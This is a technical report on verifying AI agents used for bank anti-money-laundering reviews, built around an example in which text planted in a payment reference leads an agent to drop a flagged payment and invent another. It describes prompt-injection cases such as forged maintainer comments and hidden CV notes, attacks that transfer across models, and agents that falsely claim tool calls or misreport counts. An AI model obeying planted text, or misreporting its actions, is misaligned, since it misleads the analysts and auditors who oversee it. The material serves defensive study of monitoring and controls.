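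The software also needs a rule for rounding. Solatorio's method allows a different rule for each kind of data, and one of his examples accepts 6% for a growth rate of 5.7%. But rounding T6 to the nearest thousand would turn €9,700 into €10,000 and hide that the payment was just under the threshold. Individual payments should therefore match to the cent.

If the commentary has no record references, a bank has to use a model to find the evidence for each claim. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents such a checker for questions about company filings. The checker breaks an answer into separate claims, looks for the relevant table cells and recalculates ratios and totals. It found 90.2% of false claims in the main test, but only 71.4% of those where the wrong number was within 5% of the right one. If a report changed T6 from €9,700 to €9,900, the error would be about 2%, so this checker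 could miss it, while a direct comparison with record T6 would always catch it.

FinGround also accepts recalculated figures that are within 0.5% of the right answer. That tolerance is sensible for a profit margin, but it would allow an error of €150 on a total of €30,000.

Models can also cite the wrong record. *ViTaB-A* (2026) found that the models it tested were poor at citing the table cells that supported their answers, especially when the table was in JSON. They found the right row more often than the right column. This is a reason to ask the model only for the record number, which identifies the row, and to have code read the amount or date from that row.

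A correct citation does not show how the model reached its conclusion. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. This matters little for an amount, which can be checked directly against the ledger, but more for a judgment. For example, a model could call T6 an instalment based on the payment reference, then cite the customer's file, which happens to mention a loan.

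### Signed tool results

The ledger records payments, but it may not show whether the agent ran a sanctions check. To verify that, a bank needs a reliable record of the agent's tool calls. The software that runs the tools can create one by issuing a receipt for each call. The receipt lists the tool's name, inputs, output and time, and carries a signature calculated from those details and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot forge a receipt, and any change to a signed receipt invalidates its signature.

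If an invoice contained a forged sanctions result, that result would have no receipt, so code could block the report even if every payment in it matched the ledger.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, compared receipts with the agent's prose in 1,800 artificial cases, a third of them without errors. The method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It raised false alarms in 4% of the correct cases. Software can easily compare two counts, so it probably missed most of the wrong ones because it misread the prose. Basu reports, for example, that it sometimes misread Chinese number groupings. Putting record numbers and counts in separate fields would prevent many of these errors.

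In the receipt format Basu prints, the signature covers a fingerprint of the tool's full output but not the separate fields for the result count and extracted facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts might change the count from eight to seven and leave the signature valid. A bank should sign those fields too, or recalculate them from the signed output.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools, so that a compromised agent cannot reach the key. The program distinguishes a call that succeeded from one that failed or never ran. A small model then finds claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, and code matches them to the receipts. In 60 live runs, this caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also wrongly flagged 13 of 34 honest replies. A busy compliance team would struggle with that false-alarm rate, which again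 comes from interpreting free text. A bank could instead require a receipt for every mandatory step, without using a model to interpret the prose.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four model providers and found that two sign parts of their output. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let a provider recognise its own material when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot use them to verify where the material came from. A bank that wants evidence for its auditors therefore needs its own receipts.

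Running the agent several times and comparing its answers is not a substitute for checking the report against the ledger. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) repeated compliance and data-quality tasks three times each with two recent models. Their decisions agreed about 94–95% of the time, but the sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed only 45–52% of the time.

In another test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from all 48 records of repeated runs. The records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools detected the gap in the 24 records whose tasks needed tools. A separate log, written as each tool finished, revealed it in all 48. Similarly, if an agent drops T6 every time, comparing ten of its reports won't reveal the omission.

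### Where the check fails

The check is only as complete as $S$. If the agent chooses the dates and stops one day too early, T6 might be missing from both the report and the records used to check it. A small difference in a search can also leave records out. Khatchadourian describes three runs of one task in which an agent searched for earlier fixes to a data problem. One run used a slightly different search term and found nothing, while the other two found an entry summarising 50 past cases.

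The bank can take the account and dates for the ledger search from the alert, so the agent can't choose them. Code should also search by account number rather than by text that an outsider can write. In the Unit21 test that Perelman describes, ordinary code built the search, but a punctuation mark in the customer's name still made it return the wrong person.

Code can then test $S$ against the account's balance, using

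$$\text{opening balance} + \text{money in} - \text{money out} = \text{closing balance}.$$

If an account starts with €42,000, receives nothing and ends with €12,000, its outgoing payments must total €30,000. If the query returns only seven records totalling €20,300, comparing the two totals shows that €9,700 is missing before the model writes the report.

The problem is harder if a model assigned the flags. The ledger check can confirm that the report contains everything in $F$, but it cannot detect that T6 should have been in $F$. If a language model reads payment references to decide what is suspicious, the word "instalment" could lead it to leave T6 out of $F$, and a report that accurately reproduced $F$ would then omit T6.

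A rule meant to keep reports accurate can create the same danger. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes software that removes any claim about a suspicious transaction unless a fraud-detection model gave that transaction enough weight. This should prevent invented suspicions, but it would also remove real ones that the fraud model had underrated.

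A partial remedy is to set the flags before the agent starts, using fixed rules and statistical models that do not read free text. The agent may add flags, but only a person may remove them. This keeps planted text from clearing T6, although the rules can still miss a payment they were not designed to catch.

Code is worst at catching misleading prose. If the commentary calls T6 a routine instalment, the report still passes every check on its numbers and references. The bank can limit how strongly the model may word its conclusions, as Fan and colleagues did. Their full design produced 0.75 overconfident sentences per report, compared with 2.25 when the model picked the findings. The bank can also print "not reviewed" beside every open flag, so that readers can see that the commentary contradicts the table. Neither measure can establish whether the payment really was an instalment.

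Loose matching can let false data pass the check unnoticed. If code matches payments by amount, the invented rent payment of €9,700 will match T6. If it matches by name, it can confuse two companies with similar names or treat two spellings of one payee as different companies. Matching by record number solves this within one ledger, but not when the agent compares the ledger with invoices from a supplier that uses its own numbering. In that case, code can require each payment to match only one invoice and send any ambiguous pair to a person, which is safer but creates more work.

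Finally, the ledger may contain false entries. If an insider adds the invented rent payment to it, the payment will have a valid record number and the right amount, and the report will pass the check. Signed receipts would not reveal the false entry, because they only record what the ledger returned. Basu and Maxwell both say their systems cannot detect when a tool returns false data. The bank would need evidence from outside its own records, such as confirmation from the payee's bank.

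## What do human reviewers, sampling and audit logs catch?

Ordinary code can find a missing payment but cannot judge whether T6 really was an instalment. Banks leave such questions to people, usually by having someone approve the agent's conclusion before it takes effect. How much the reviewer catches depends largely on what information they see.

### Approving what the agent wrote

Agents often write the explanations in their own approval requests, so a misled agent gives a misleading explanation. When Choi and colleagues forged a comment from a software project's maintainer, Claude Code asked the user to approve a command described as "Install the starship-auth package as suggested by maintainer", though no maintainer had suggested it. A bank's agent could similarly ask an analyst to close the alert on T6 because compliance had approved the payment, when the only "approval" was text in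 the payment reference.

A warning from a separate model can also mislead the reviewer. The output guard model AlignmentCheck referred 14 attacks to a person, but in 13 of them it gave reasons unrelated to the attack. A reviewer who looked into those reasons could easily have found nothing wrong and approved the action.

People rarely notice attacks on AI agents without help. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts often did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

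Compliance staff already use text written by models to decide how closely to look at a case. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts said the system's narratives helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. This saves time, but a misleading narrative could mean that no one opens the original records.

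There is some evidence that finance staff defer to AI. Wisconsin School of Business reports that financial managers at companies that use AI accepted valuations nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the audit evidence came from an AI system instead of a person. But telling staff to be more sceptical could backfire, because auditors who feel their AI skills are inadequate discount good AI-supported advice (Gies College of Business, 2026).

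What a company calls its AI agents may also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In an experiment described in AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, HR and finance professionals reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought an "AI employee" had done the work. However, The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that the label generally made little difference, and that the substantial drop was among managers whose companies put AI agents on their organisational charts.

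Asking for approval more often does not solve the problem either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which some people prefer to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell users enough to make an informed decision.

### Putting the record beside the claim

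*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval screen should show. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into "report.csv". The request to send that file to the auditor still looks harmless.

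Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. They used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

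The facts on the last two screens came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of linking the facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

Reviewers took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the linked screen than with a short description, which adds roughly five hours per 1,000 alerts. The extra time seems worthwhile because the linked screen halved the number of harmful approvals. But reviewers still approved a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half the requests were harmful. An analyst who sees one bad case in 200 would probably be less alert.

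For the false report on the eight payments, the screen could include these rows:

| In the report | In the original records |
|---|---|
| T3, payee A, €9,400, flagged | T3, payee A, €9,400, flagged |
| Rent, €9,700, no flag | No such payment |
| Nothing | T6, payee A, €9,700, flagged, not reviewed |

Ordinary code should choose the rows, as in the ledger check, because a model could leave out T6. The screen should also show T7's full reference, marked as the customer's own words, because an analyst may recognise a request to hide a payment even when a guard model has missed the request.

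### How many closed alerts to re-check

A bank can also re-check a sample of alerts after analysts or agents have closed them. If $K$ of $N$ closed alerts are wrong and the bank picks $n$ at random, the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of picking at least one wrong alert:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the number of possible samples with no wrong alert, divided by the number of all possible samples. For 1,000 closed alerts, five of which hide a suppressed flag, the results are:

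| Alerts re-checked | Chance of picking at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 450 | 95% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 alerts is weak evidence that the agent is working well. If 50 of the 1,000 alerts were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them about 7% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the person re-checking an alert always recognises a wrong one. If they recognise only half, the 23% falls to 12%. Someone who rereads the agent's summary without opening the ledger may recognise far fewer.

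Code can compare all 1,000 reports with the ledger, so a bank has little reason to use sampling to find missing flags. Sampling is more useful for questions that need judgment, such as whether the customer's explanation justified closing the alert.

Choosing alerts by risk works better than random sampling if the bank has a good idea of where the errors are. In the example below, the bank classes 200 of the 1,000 alerts as high-risk and re-checks 50 in total. The middle column assumes that four of the five wrong alerts are in the high-risk group. The last column assumes that an attacker has kept all five out of that group.

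| How the bank picks 50 alerts | Four of five are high-risk | None is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 23% | 23% |
| All from the high-risk group | 69% | 0% |
| 25 from each group | 43% | 15% |

An attacker could cause the situation in the last column if a language model assigns the risk. The reference that leads the agent to describe T6 as a routine instalment could also lead it to give the alert a low risk score. The same text would then suppress the flag and keep the case out of the sample.

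The bank should therefore base the risk groups on things an outsider's wording cannot change, such as the amounts, the monitoring system's flags and the number of payments to one payee. It should also pick some alerts at random, in case the risk rules are wrong. If a re-check finds planted text, the bank can search every account for similar wording, which may reveal more cases than further sampling would.

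### Planted test records

A bank can more directly measure how often its agent omits flags by planting test payments that it has flagged as suspicious. It mixes them with the agent's ordinary work and checks whether each flag appears in the report. If 97 of 100 flags appear, the agent has omitted 3%.

Each test should have two versions, one with planted text and one without. If the agent drops a flag in both, the cause is probably an ordinary error. If it drops flags more often in the version with planted text, the difference measures the effect of that text. The bank should also include innocent payments, because an agent that flags everything would pass a test containing only suspicious ones.

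Convincing test records are hard to make. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to copies of agents' records to see whether readers would notice. They first required that a strong model, shown an original and its altered copy together, do no better than chance at picking out the altered one. Their method needed five rounds of repairs to meet that standard.

If an agent loses none of 100 flags in testing, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the bank would need 598 tests with no failures, because $0.995^{598} \approx 5\%$. The tests should use many different wordings, since 598 copies of one sentence would mostly measure the agent's response to that sentence.

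A test record that gets into the real ledger would be a fabricated transaction in the bank's books, and an analyst might report a fictional customer to the authorities. The bank can avoid this by running the tests on a copy of the ledger and the monitoring system. It should keep the list of test record numbers where the agent cannot read it, and have its filing and payment software reject anything on that list. It also needs to remove the test results from the agent's memory and from any data that will train the monitoring system.

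A test on a copy does not show whether analysts would catch the errors that remain. The bank could occasionally put a false report about a test account in an analyst's queue, then reveal the test as soon as the analyst has decided what to do.

### Tamper-evident logs

If an investigator wants to know why T6 disappeared, they need a log that nobody has changed since. A common method uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each log entry includes the hash of the one before. The hash of entry $i$ is

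$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel i \parallel m_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m_i$ is the entry's content and $\parallel$ means joining the pieces together.

If someone edits entry 7, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 8. They could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, so the bank should regularly store the latest hash where the log's administrators cannot change it. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive data instead of the encrypted data. A bank could therefore erase personal data once it is no longer legally required to keep it, and still verify the chain.

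A hash chain can be valid even when its entries are false. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when the software calculated the hashes.

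A log with a valid chain can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for such logs, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Gaps can also occur without any attack. Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the records looked complete.

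In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write. Dai and colleagues tested this approach by keeping a separate log of messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed. In one test, code that compared the two logs found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, people who read only the agent's record noticed 37% of alterations, and the best model noticed about half. For a sanctions check, a bank could compare the agent's log with the screening system's own list of queries.

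The outside log must cover more than the model's messages. When the researchers made the software change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, the log of messages also showed a pass. The log of programs contained the real result, which revealed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed.

The log of the attack on T6 could be completely accurate and free of tampering. It would contain eight records from the ledger, including the text planted in the reference on T7, and a report that leaves out T6. An investigator could use it to compare the report with what the agent read. If an analyst approved the report, the log could also contain that approval, but as Zhao points out, this would not show what the analyst understood.

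### Rerunning a case

To rerun the case without the reference on T7, an investigator needs a stored copy of the original conditions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out most of the following list, to which a bank should add the agent's memory and any rejected drafts:

- the analyst's request, the system prompt and the memory entries that the agent retrieved
- every tool call, with its inputs, full result and any errors
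- the exact model version and the settings that the software sent
- the tool descriptions and the rules for when the agent stops
- the final report and any earlier drafts that failed a check

Hashes of the tool results are not enough, because they can show that a result changed but not what it was before. When an agent's decisions varied between runs, Khatchadourian's software rewrote the logs and left the tool outputs empty, so he could not use those records to check whether the evidence supported the agent's answers.

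The files also need to be organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested whether a model acting as an auditor could reconstruct 44 decisions about trading strategies. It reconstructed all 44 when the files were linked by stage of work, but none when the same files had no links. The model could make only a limited number of lookups, so an investigator without that limit might do better.

If an investigator reruns the agent to answer a question about T7, the rerun should use the saved tool results, since the live ledger may have changed. The bank also needs a rule for handling new queries that have no saved result. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the investigator can still read the stored record but cannot repeat the run exactly.

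A single rerun proves little, because a model can decide the same case differently from one run to the next. In Khatchadourian's tests on money-laundering alerts and similar cases, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 82% of cases, and Gemini Flash did so on 68%. These are old models, but newer ones can have the same problem. If T6 is missing from eight of ten runs with the reference and from none of ten without it, chance is a poor explanation, because a split that extreme would occur only about once in 2,800 times if the reference made no difference.

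### A second model as checker

A second model can check for errors that a comparison with the ledger would miss. *FinVerify* (2026) classified 190 wrong answers from financial agents and found that 32 used the wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation. Every number in such an answer could match its source.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Let $A$ mean that planted text misleads the agent and $B$ that it misleads the checker. Then

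$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

Text that has misled one model is much more likely to mislead another. In the competition described earlier, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models. If planted text misleads the agent 0.5% of the time and the checker 1% of the time, and these failures are independent, both fail in 0.005% of cases, or one in 20,000. If the checker is instead misled in 44–81% of the cases where the agent is, both fail in 0.22–0.41% of cases, or roughly one in 450 to one in 250. This is only a rough guide, because the checker has a different task from the agent.

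A second model bought from a different company can still fail on the same attacks as the first. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all presenting the situation as a simulation, that worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. But none of the tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A checker can therefore catch many attacks when it is more robust than the agent, but it adds little protection when it is weaker.

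The bank can make the checker's failures more independent of the agent's by giving the two models different material. If the checker receives the report and the ledger records without their references, the text on T7 can reach it only if the agent copied that text into the report. A person still has to judge the customer's explanation, because the checker then cannot. The two models can also make the same ordinary mistakes, such as treating T3 and T6 as duplicates.

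False alarms may limit the use of a second model more than missed errors do. In *FinVerBench* (2026), which tested models on checking financial statements, 12 of 14 complete runs found at least 87% of the observable errors. The models had more trouble telling real errors from normal discrepancies in financial data. *FinVerBench* therefore suggests using them to screen statements before a professional decides what matters.

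If a second model checks the report and returns only a verdict, the human reviewer has little to work with. The bank should require the model to identify the record and the sentence that conflict, so that code or a person can confirm the problem.

Guo and colleagues warn that analysts may check less themselves once they trust an automated checker, and they recommend regular spot checks. The random sample of closed alerts should include reports that the second model approved, because these will include any reports in which planted text misled both models.
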